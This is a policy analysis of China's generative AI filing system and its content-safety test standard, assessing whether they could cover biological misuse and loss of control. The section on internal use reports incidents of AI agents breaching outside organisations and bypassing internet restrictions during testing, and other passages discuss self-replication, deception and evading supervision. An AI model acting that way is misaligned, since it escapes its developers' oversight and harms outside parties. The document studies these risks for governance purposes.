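# Could China's Model Filing System Be Used to Oversee Catastrophic AI Risks?

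## What is China's model filing system?

China's model filing system is a procedure companies must complete before offering a generative AI service, such as a chatbot or image generator, to the Chinese public. The Chinese term is *beian* (备案), roughly "placing on record". A company assesses its own service, sends the results to a local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and gives officials accounts for testing the service. If the officials are satisfied, they issue a filing number and the service can open. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filing for 1,245 services, according to the CAC's notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

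The CAC uses the filing procedure mainly to keep AI services from producing content that Chinese law prohibits, especially political content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) recommends that Chinese regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or that escapes human control. Whether filing could include such tests depends first on what the law requires and how much power it gives the regulator.

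### The Interim Measures and Article 17

The filing system's legal basis is a short regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The CAC and six other central regulators issued it on 10 July 2023 (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023), and it took effect on 15 August. The CAC leads on enforcement. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places the CAC directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, which helps explain why the agency's work on AI gives so much weight to controlling information.

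China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, have a fairly narrow scope. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company that offers its model through a programming interface, so that other software can call on it, also counts as a provider. The Measures do not cover research or internal use if the public has no access.

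Article 17 narrows the group further by requiring only services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (one common English translation) to undergo a security assessment and file. The CAC had already used this phrase in its 2018 rules for online platforms. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the phrase covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streams and similar services, as well as anything else that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or that could "incite the public to engage in specific activities". Applied to AI, this definition covers nearly every chatbot available to the public.

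The system covers services based on their potential influence on the public, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. It therefore includes a modest companion chatbot but not a far stronger model that a company keeps for its own engineers.

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau, describes the steps between submission and approval. The company first obtains a form from its provincial cyberspace office. It then assesses itself against the criteria in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 and assembles a file: a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It submits the file with test accounts to the provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service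 falls short, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. If it passes, the provincial office sends the file to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical evaluation. The central CAC then either grants a filing number or requires the company to start the filing again. Local practice varies in details. Shanghai, for instance, issued a notice in April 2024 telling providers located there to submit to the municipal cyberspace office, as summarised in Mok (2024), *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

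The Guangzhou list requires companies to supply two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional content review switched on and one without it. Officials can therefore question the model without that outer layer of filtering. They still can't see everything the model is able to do, because it keeps whatever refusals its developer trained into it. But they have more access than the public does, and a tester looking for dangerous knowledge would want at least that much.

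Apps that just call an already filed model follow a lighter procedure. They need only register with the local office, and the Guangzhou guide exempts them from the security assessment report.

### Registration or licence?

Observers have disagreed for years about whether the filing system is a form of registration or licensing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, contrasts the views of two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan holds that regulators turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied with the model.

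The legal text supports Angela Huyue Zhang's reading. Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers providers to the filing procedure in the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user sees next in a feed. Those rules let a company file up to ten working days after it launches its service. A separate article, Article 23, covers permits and requires providers to obtain one where another law demands it. This separation would be odd if filing were itself a permit. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, classes the scheme as a "business registration requirement".

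Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing, and found that in practice there were two parallel procedures. The older algorithm filing was largely a formality. For generative AI open to the public, officials had added a much harder procedure, in which they tested the model directly, sometimes over several rounds, while the company retrained it until the officials were satisfied. The Interim Measures hardly describe this second procedure, and one of the lawyers said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

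The same interviews help explain why the dispute has lasted. According to one lawyer, a company cannot really fail, because it can adjust its model and try again, and some companies may do this for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot count the refusals. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had been filed, but this is weak evidence of how strict officials were, because academic institutions had built 60 of those models and may never have meant to release them.

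Sheehan has the stronger case on whether regulators can block a launch. Bit Wise concluded that regulators clearly get access before launch and can keep a service offline if its content control or another safety issue does not satisfy them. The Guangzhou guide, an official document independent of those interviews, supports this, since it provides for a service failing at either the provincial or the central stage. Filing may legally be a registration, but in effect the CAC can refuse a service, or at least delay it for as long as it likes.

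Whether a regulator can refuse a launch or only record it matters moderately for ordinary content rules, since officials can order a company to fix a chatbot after release. It is decisive for a dangerous model, because a regulator that only records launches learns about the danger when the public does, and by then someone may have used the model to do harm. To prevent that harm, a regulator must be able to refuse the launch. Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, calls filing a "release gate" for this reason and notes that companies can pass through it quickly when they prepare, citing the search company Baidu, which released its chatbot Ernie Bot 16 days after the Measures took effect.

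Hogue-Spears stresses that the Measures regulate the service rather than the model. If the CAC keeps a chatbot from launching, the company can still use the model on its own computers. The CAC's authority does continue after launch. Under Article 19, providers must give inspectors technical help and explain their training data and algorithms. Under Article 21, regulators can suspend a service in serious cases or when a provider refuses to correct a violation.

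The power to refuse a filing is also of little use to a regulator that does not know what to look for. There is no official account of what the CAC or its contractors test, though every insider Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the top priority. One lawyer added that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and might reserve the thorough procedure for a smaller group of high-risk models. There were 190 filings then, less than a sixth of the current total.

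### The two meanings of *anquan*

Article 17 requires an *anquan pinggu* (安全评估), usually translated as "security assessment", though "safety assessment" would be just as correct. In English, safety concerns harm in general, as in aviation, while security usually implies an attacker. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains. The standard behind the filing assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, therefore has two English names. The translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, while Zhang and colleagues call it "Basic Security Requirements".

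In Chinese internet regulation, *anquan* has an even broader meaning. According to DigiChina's foreword to the 2018 rules, a key element of the government's idea of cybersecurity is the potential of online services to destabilise public opinion or mobilise people. The word alone therefore doesn't show whether an *anquan* assessment concerns political content, hacking or a catastrophe. The 2018 rules, for example, instruct companies to assess their measures against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". Here "losing control" refers to crowds, not to AI systems as it would in the AI safety literature.

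The ambiguity of *anquan* can also make it unclear whether a document is referring to catastrophic risks. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI *anquan* incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The phrase's place in that list supports their reading, but the phrase itself doesn't specify what sort of incident the planners had in mind. When a Chinese document calls for stronger AI *anquan*, the meaning depends on what it goes on to describe, whether that is forbidden speech, stolen data or mass casualties.

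### Catastrophic risk, biological misuse and loss of control

Zhang and colleagues define a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that causes deaths, injuries or losses on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, with a lower bound of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack that cut off a region's electricity in midwinter and killed hundreds of people would qualify. They chose the lower bound to agree with the most severe tier in China's disaster relief plan and with California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI. An event can meet this definition without threatening humanity as a whole.

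Biological misuse is the use of an AI system to help make or spread harmful biological agents. For example, someone with no laboratory training might follow a chatbot's instructions to grow and release a dangerous virus.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It would occur if an AI agent copied itself to outside servers and kept acquiring computing power after its developer had tried to switch it off.

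Officials already check models' answers during filing, so they might come across some dangerous biological advice. But they could read thousands of answers without seeing any sign of loss of control, which concerns what a system does over time, often with tools and without a person watching.

The Interim Measures do not mention biological misuse or loss of control by name. Article 4 requires services to respect core socialist values, fair treatment, intellectual property, the rights of others, and accuracy. Its bans on content that endangers national security or advocates terrorism could perhaps cover instructions for making a weapon, but they apply to what a service produces, not to what a model can do. However, Article 17 leaves the content of the assessment to "relevant state provisions", which the state can change without amending the Measures. Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher,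 concludes that extending the assessment to dangerous abilities would need new standards but "no new legal theory". The CAC already examines services before launch and can hold them back, which raises the question of whether it could also test for biological misuse and loss of control at that stage.

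## What does the pre-launch test measure?

The pre-launch test mainly measures how often a model's answers contain material that Chinese regulators prohibit or consider harmful. A company asks its own model provocative questions, counts the answers that contain such material and compares their share with a fixed limit. The company also checks that the model refuses certain questions and answers others, and samples the training data for prohibited material. The test does not measure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it could escape its operators' control.

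The rules are in GB/T 45654-2025, published as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and in force since 1 November 2025. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance, oversaw the drafting. The drafters included state institutes, universities, and companies that must file their own services, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but the Guangzhou guide shows that companies seeking a filing number follow it in practice.

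### The 31 risks

An appendix to the standard lists 31 "safety risks" in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Number of risks | What the risks cover | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography, false information, other illegal content | 400 (50 each) |
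| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 450 (50 each) |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other | 100 (20 each) |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | 140 (20 each) |
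| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, unhelpful content | 40 (20 each) |

None of the 31 risks explicitly covers biology, weapons, hacking or autonomous behaviour. An assessor might count instructions for a biological attack as promotion of terrorism, a danger to national security or a danger to someone's health. But an accurate, neutrally worded method for growing a dangerous virus doesn't promote anything, and a reader checking for political or abusive language could easily let it through. The best fit is probably the last item in the socialist values group, "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". That item would cover the method if another Chinese law prohibited it, but the standard doesn't prompt companies to write questions about viruses under that heading.

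Elsewhere, the standard treats hacking as a threat to the service. Companies must check user inputs for attacks on the model and inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave. These measures don't show whether the service could help a hacker attack someone else.

The group on specific services lists two risks, that the model's answers are badly wrong or that they are of no use. Neither is loss of control, although the group mentions automatic control systems and critical infrastructure. The main text likewise requires companies to make answers more accurate and more helpful. That is sensible for a medical chatbot, but in a test for biological misuse, the concern is that the model will give accurate and helpful answers to dangerous questions.

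China Media Project concluded that the standard's procedures protect citizens and users but put the regime's political security first. The question quotas support this only in part, since discrimination gets slightly more questions than socialist values. The standard also covers privacy, copyright and defamation, which concern regulators elsewhere too. But its list as a whole describes harmful speech and commercial misconduct, so a company could test every item thoroughly without learning anything about its model's most dangerous abilities.

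### Questions, samples and pass marks

The company first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, covering every type of content the service generates and every language it supports. The standard defines these as questions that could draw risky output from the model. The company must update the bank at least once a month and write down how its staff will recognise each of the 31 risks in an answer.

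It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and has people read the answers. In a second check, also on at least 1,000 questions, software marks the answers using keywords and classification models, which sort text into categories. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, so a model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass.

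The 90% threshold applies to all the risks together, with no separate threshold for each. A risk with the minimum 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 would supply about ten questions to a sample of 1,000. The model could answer all ten badly and still pass with up to 90 bad answers on other risks. Even if TC260 added biological weapons to the list as a thirty-second risk, a model could fail every question on the subject and still pass the test.

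A separate test checks which questions the model refuses. The company builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks under socialist values and discrimination. It builds another bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, covering China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs" (people the state honours for dying in its cause), as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The company then tests the model on at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second.

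The limit on unnecessary refusals stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to answer whenever a user mentions politics or history. It also reflects a general rule in the standard that the model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. Read literally, this rule requires the model to answer a question about growing a virus if the user words it as ordinary laboratory work. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since the bank of questions the model must answer contains no laboratory science, but the wording suggests that they were not thinking about dangerous technical knowledge.

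### Training data and keywords

The company must also check the model's training data. Before collecting data from a website, supplier or open dataset, it samples the source and rejects it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". This term covers all of the 31 risks except inaccuracy and unhelpfulness. After collection, the company samples the data again and applies the same limit. It must then filter all the remaining data before training.

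To test the result, staff inspect at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software inspects at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% must be clean. The company also keeps a filtering list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each risk under socialist values and at least 100 for each form of discrimination, so political risks do get more weight here.

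The standard's checks on training data have the most potential to reduce a model's dangerous abilities, because a model can hardly learn a laboratory technique from papers it wasn't trained on. But a scientific article on making a virus spread more easily would currently count as clean, since it contains none of the 29 kinds of prohibited information.

The rest of the assessment mostly covers records and procedures. Assessors look for licences for open datasets, consent from people whose personal information appears in the data, training for the workers who label it, a working complaints channel, backups, and measures for handling emergencies with the model. The company must meet every expected result under each heading, apart from a few optional ones. The standard therefore requires a lot of work, even though it tolerates many bad answers. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter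 measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### The lost sentence on biological weapons

The standard went through four published versions in about eighteen months, and one of them did mention catastrophic dangers.

| Version | Listed risks | Where the 90% pass mark appears | Long-term risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 draft | 31 | Main text | No mention |
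| February 2024 technical document | 31 | Main text | One sentence |
| May 2024 draft national standard | 31 | Reference appendix only | No mention |
| April 2025 national standard | 31 | Main text and reference appendix | No mention |

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) already had the five groups of risks, the question banks and the pass marks that companies use today. The final *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) added a sentence to its general provisions telling companies to "pay close attention to the long-term risks that generative AI may pose". The sentence also told them to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger of people using generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical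 weapons.

This sentence covers both biological misuse and much of what people mean by loss of control. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a precedent for testing catastrophic risks, though they describe the document as a draft. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported at the time that the document was final. The precedent is therefore somewhat stronger than Zhang and colleagues suggest, because TC260 had adopted the wording. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that companies' self-assessments for filing largely followed the document.

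The sentence nonetheless had little force. TC260 required the safety assessment to cover chapters 5 to 8 of the document, but the sentence was in chapter 4. It also had no question bank, sample or pass mark. A company could report that it fully met the requirements without considering self-replication or biological weapons.

The sentence was gone by May 2024. The draft national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), replaced the general provisions with an overview of cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final standard omits both the overview and the sentence, and none of its 31 risks replaces the sentence.

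Neither version explains the deletion. The drafters may have thought that an instruction nobody could test did not belong in a national standard. They also cut material unrelated to catastrophic risks, such as a duty to assess the chip supply chain, which was still in the May 2024 draft. TC260 still covers weapons and loss of control in its non-binding Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the framework's second version discusses catastrophic risks in more depth. However, the warning is now in a document that companies are free to ignore, rather than one they used for filing.

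The October 2023 draft also required a company to reassess its model and file again after an important update. Every later version dropped the second filing and requires only a new in-house assessment. This deletion could matter for dangerous models because an update can make a model much more capable, and under the current standard the company can judge for itself whether the new version is still safe.

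### Content tests and dangerous-capability evaluations

The test in GB/T 45654-2025 measures whether a service's answers break content rules and whether the model refuses when it should. A dangerous-capability evaluation instead measures whether a model can do something dangerous, even if its developer has trained it to refuse.

Suppose one model knows enough virology to guide a beginner through growing a dangerous pathogen but refuses every question on the subject. Another knows almost no virology and answers the same questions with harmless generalities. Both could get a perfect score on a content test. A dangerous-capability evaluation would distinguish them, because only the first could do harm if its refusals failed.

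Refusals sometimes fail because a user finds a wording that gets past them, and anyone who obtains the model can retrain it to stop refusing. Refusing does not remove the knowledge from the model, so a regulator that has seen only refusals cannot tell how much damage would follow if they failed, or how well the company needs to guard the model against theft.

The 90% pass mark in the Chinese test, though, applies to answers that have not gone through the company's outer filters, because the Standardization Administration of China defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. Officials see similar answers through the unfiltered test account. To measure what the model could do without its trained refusals as well, a tester would have to bypass them or use a version that never had them.

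The two kinds of test also cover different subjects. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that helped draft the February 2024 document, evaluates models for dangerous abilities in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). It covers seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled autonomous AI research and development
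- self-replication
- collusion

The filing standard's 31 risks include none of these, although its item on false information touches on persuasion.

### What a sample of 1,000 answers can show

Even if the questions covered biological weapons, the sample size would limit what a company could conclude from the answers. A model that gave no bad answers to 1,000 questions would do far better than the standard requires, but its true failure rate could still be above zero, since the sample may have missed the failures by chance.

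If the model gives a bad answer with probability *p* each time, and the answers are independent, the chance of 1,000 clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would give at least one bad answer in more than 95% of such tests. After 1,000 clean answers, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

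For other sample sizes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of clean answers, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million times, a company would need about 3 million clean answers. Reading them at one minute each would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Software could mark them faster, but if it wrongly flagged one answer in 100, staff would still have to read 30,000.

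For most of the 31 risks, this precision would be unnecessary. A defamatory or politically unacceptable answer usually does limited harm, and the company can correct the model afterwards. The total harm also grows roughly in proportion to the number of bad answers, so the failure rate is a sensible measure. Companies would probably meet a much stricter limit by making their models refuse more legitimate questions.

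A catastrophe does not average out in this way. If one conversation helps someone release a dangerous virus, 999 harmless ones do not make up for it, and nobody can correct the model in time. People seeking dangerous information can also keep trying. If a model fails to refuse 0.3% of dangerous requests, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. The real chance could be higher, because an attacker can learn from each attempt and choose wordings that are not in the company's question bank.

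The figure of one in a million is only an illustration. To build a weapon, an attacker would need many correct answers, as well as materials and practical skill. How low the failure rate has to be depends on how much the model's answers would help an attacker, which a content test does not measure. This is a practical reason to test ability directly. If evaluators have good evidence that a model does not know enough to help, nobody has to show that it refuses 999,999 times out of a million. The evidence is never complete, since evaluators may fail to bring out an ability that the model has, but it can make the reliability of refusals much less important.

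### Could the same test carry stricter requirements?

Zhang and colleagues see the standard as a foundation for the catastrophic-risk tests they recommend, because it already requires companies to test models before launch and meet numerical limits. They would add the new tests to the existing assessments. One of the authors, Geng Hong of Fudan University, probably helped draft the standard, since its list of main drafters includes a Hong Geng and Fudan was one of the drafting organisations.

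Much of the existing procedure would carry over to tests for catastrophic risks. Companies already build question banks with a minimum number of questions for each risk, write down how to judge the answers, draw random samples, and combine human marking with software. They update the questions every month, which would help because models and attack methods change quickly. The standard also sets separate thresholds for parts of the test, 90% for content and 95% for refusals. TC260 could give biological misuse its own question bank and a much stricter threshold, so that good answers about copyright could not make up for bad ones about pathogens. It could also add dangerous laboratory methods to the material that companies filter out of training data, though a crude filter would also remove a lot of legitimate biology.

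Zhang and colleagues go a little too far in taking the numerical limits as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" standards. The 90% mark limits how a model behaves, and a very capable model can meet it as easily as a weak one. But the mark does show that regulators are willing to set numerical conditions for a launch.

Adding questions about pathogens to the current test would make it a better test of content. To make it a test of ability, TC260 would have to change how companies prepare the model and interpret the score. Testers would first need to get past the model's trained refusals, and a high share of correct answers would then be a reason for alarm. Question banks and random samples would still be useful, since questions can test biological knowledge.

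Loss of control is much harder to fit into the test. To find out whether a model can copy itself or evade supervision, testers have to give it tools and a task on isolated computers and watch what it does over many steps. The standard has no procedure for this, and adding questions to the question bank would not create one.

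## Which AI systems never go through filing?

An AI system goes through filing only when someone offers it as a service to the public in mainland China. A company does not have to file a powerful model if only its own staff use it, or if it sells access only to foreign users. Developers also do not appear to need to file when they publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download, run and modify. Apps built on a filed model, and later versions of that model, go through a lighter check or none.

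### Research and internal use

The drafters of the Interim Measures deliberately left out research and internal use. The April 2023 draft applied to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that the final text dropped "develops" and added an explicit exception for research and internal use. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, credit the change to public comments on the draft and say it greatly reduced the burden on companies at the development stage.

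The exception does little to weaken the regulator's control of public opinion, because a chatbot that nobody outside the company can use has no influence on the public. But it leaves out a period when loss of control is a danger. During training and testing, developers give new models tools and let them work for long stretches with few people watching. Staff may also use the newest model on the company's own code and servers. If a model copied itself to outside computers at that stage, this could happen months before the developer had prepared anything to file.

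Models from American developers reached outside systems in this way in 2026. OpenAI found in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents had probably attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported similar breaches by Anthropic's models. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

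These incidents show that a model can act outside its intended limits without a public launch. They were far from catastrophic, and they do not show that a model could evade its developer for long. If a similar incident happened at a Chinese company, filing would not cover the test or the training run.

Internal models also carry some risk of biological misuse. Fewer people can access them, but a developer may keep versions with weaker refusals than the public one, and anyone who stole such a version would get it without the filters on the public product.

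"Internal" use can include many people. Li and Xu's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, an article from the law firm Guantao, gives the example of Zhejiang University, which installed a DeepSeek model on its own systems and built an assistant on it. The Interim Measures do not specify how many students or employees an organisation can serve before they count as the public.

Separate ethics-review rules cover universities and companies that do AI research, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), also from Han Kun. These rules rely mainly on each institution's own ethics committee and do not require unreleased models to be filed.

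### Tools for businesses and services abroad

The April 2023 draft covered companies that served the public "directly or indirectly", according to PwC's summary, but the final Measures cover only those that serve it directly. On that reading, a developer that sells a model to a bank for the bank's own staff does not need to file.

Industry insiders told Bit Wise that, in practice, officials interpret "public-facing" fairly broadly and may include some products meant only for business customers. Baidu made separate algorithm filings for its consumer chatbot and its enterprise products, although under the older and easier procedure. Wang and Yang, in *企业如何正确认识算法备案？*, another Guantao article, also advise companies to read Article 17's phrase about public opinion broadly. Even a broad reading does not cover a tool the public cannot use.

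Specialised biology software is probably the most worrying example. A company could sell drug makers a protein-design model without filing it, as long as the model wasn't open to the public. The seller would know its customers and could write conditions into their contracts, which makes misuse by a member of the public much less likely. But the customers would have laboratories and skills that most chatbot users lack, so a malicious employee could do more harm with the model. Filing also doesn't cover the risk that a business loses control of an agent it has given access to its internal systems.

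The rules also give companies some reason to offer products that don't require filing. Bit Wise noted that public products face much higher hurdles than enterprise ones, and that companies might turn to business customers or launch abroad while they wait for a filing number in China.

A launch abroad needs no filing because Article 2 covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. The Chinese term for "domestic" excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries, according to a translator's note in the English version of TC260's standard. A Chinese company could therefore open a chatbot in Hong Kong or Singapore without a filing number.

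The Measures also cover foreign services that reach users in mainland China. If one breaks the rules, under Article 20 the CAC notifies other agencies so that they can take "technical measures" against it, which in practice usually means blocking. This focus on users in mainland China makes sense for a system designed to control what people there read, but much less sense for biological misuse, because someone abroad could use a Chinese model to make a pathogen that then spreads to China.

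### Apps built on a filed model

Apps that call a filed model only have to register and don't need to submit a safety assessment report. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 435 registered apps and functions at the end of 2025, compared with 748 filed services. Local offices registered 330 of the 435 that year.

The lighter procedure is reasonable if the concern is prohibited content. The company behind the model has already tested its answers, and in a February 2024 technical document, TC260 told companies building on someone else's foundation model to use a filed one. An app that only puts a new interface on a chatbot adds little danger. The app developer's instructions could weaken the model's safeguards, but they wouldn't change what it learned about biology in training.

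The risk of losing control of a model depends much more on the app. A model that can only answer questions in a chat window has few ways to act. Once an app developer connects it to the necessary tools, the same model may be able to run code, send messages, spend money or work unattended for days. The original filing may have involved none of these tools.

Officials could still catch some problems. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau lists test accounts among the materials for registration as well as filing, so the local office can try the app itself. But it would not have the company's own assessment, and the 31 risks in the filing standard would give it no reason to look for autonomous behaviour.

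### Changes after filing

A filed service can also become more dangerous after it receives its filing number. Further training may give the model new scientific knowledge or weaken its refusals, which increases the risk of biological misuse. New tools may let it act with less supervision. Hogue-Spears warns that either kind of change can "cross a threshold the original filing never contemplated".

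Article 17 mentions formalities for "modification" of a filing, so a filing is not permanent under the law. But it is difficult to decide which changes require a new safety test, since TC260 leaves it to the company to reassess a model after an update. The current standard also mentions retesting after an update as one example of how a company might keep its model's answers safe.

Suppose a company files a chatbot in January. By July it has trained the model on far more biology and computer code and connected it to a web browser. The company would have to decide for itself whether the change was important and whether the new version passed a test that covers neither pathogens nor autonomous action.

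China's rules for AI companions, chatbots that simulate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, took effect in July 2026. According to Xie, Ren and Zhou, the provider must assess the service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office if new technology changes the service substantially, or once it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The Interim Measures contain no comparable list of triggers.

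### Open weights

Publishing open weights creates the largest gap for biological misuse. The Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention weights. A developer that posts its weights online is distributing a file that other people will use to generate content. Anyone who uses the weights to offer a public service in mainland China, such as a chatbot, must file that service, and this includes the developer. But a person who runs the model on their own computers for their own purposes is not a provider, so they do not have to file.

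A filed service has several layers of protection around the model. The company can block keywords and screen answers before the user sees them. Article 14 of the Measures requires it to act against users who engage in illegal activities, for instance by limiting or ending their access, and to report them to the authorities. In a February 2024 document, TC260 told companies to take measures such as suspending a user who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day.

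None of these protections comes with the downloaded weights. Losing the limit on repeated attempts matters because a persistent user can get an answer even from a model that almost always refuses. A service provider can notice the attempts and stop them, but nobody monitors them on a private computer. The model's trained refusals do come with the weights, but users can try to train them away, so even a very good test of the filed service would be weak evidence of how a modified copy behaves.

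Enforcement after the fact also stops working, because regulators can suspend a service but, as Hogue-Spears points out, cannot recall released weights. Developers face the same limit when dealing with loss of control. If a developer finds that its model deceives users or resists instructions when working as an agent, it can correct its own service but cannot correct or shut down the copies other people are running.

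Open weights have a safety benefit because independent researchers can examine a model without the developer's permission. But they can do this only after publication, when any dangerous ability they find is already available to everyone else. To prevent biological misuse of an open model, someone has to test it before the weights go online.

### The release of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a recent example of a Chinese open release. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. At launch, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 performed in real work, and noted that outside developers could not yet inspect the model. Two days after the launch, the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest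 Open-Source LLM* (2026) welcomed it and described K3 as close to the world's leading closed models in overall intelligence.

Moonshot published the model's weights on the promised day. According to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), the licence lets people download the model, modify it, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) and run it on their own machines.

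K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer, since its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). In the ChinaTalk podcast *Kimi and Xi*, staff writer Aqib Zakaria estimated that running it would take about a dozen GPUs, the specialised chips used to run AI models, and a couple of million dollars. He thought this was "certainly not insurmountable" for an organisation or a rich individual. His colleague Jordan Schneider suggested that cloud companies might refuse to rent computers to dangerous customers. That would help only if the companies knew what their customers were doing, and it would not stop anyone who owned the hardware.

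Observers saw little sign that officials had checked K3 for dangerous abilities. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Zakaria wrote that it came out "without any fuss" and "seemingly without close scrutiny", and that the Chinese government did not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. In the podcast, he said he could see no government system for recognising a dangerous new model before its release.

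This evidence covers only what outsiders could see. Zakaria himself wrote that Chinese developers keep regular informal contact with regulators. He thought a company with an unusually dangerous model would probably tell them and seek informal approval, for fear of a crackdown if it released the model too hastily. Irene Zhang, another ChinaTalk writer, said that the authorities do not officially test for biological risks before a release, but that the CAC is probably in close contact with the laboratories. She doubted that it had no idea what their models could do.

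Other evidence makes this plausible. Bit Wise's interviews suggested that the CAC keeps talking to companies after their services go online. Hogue-Spears reports that in July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The ministry is a different agency and had a different concern, but the meeting shows that officials discuss models with their developers before launch.

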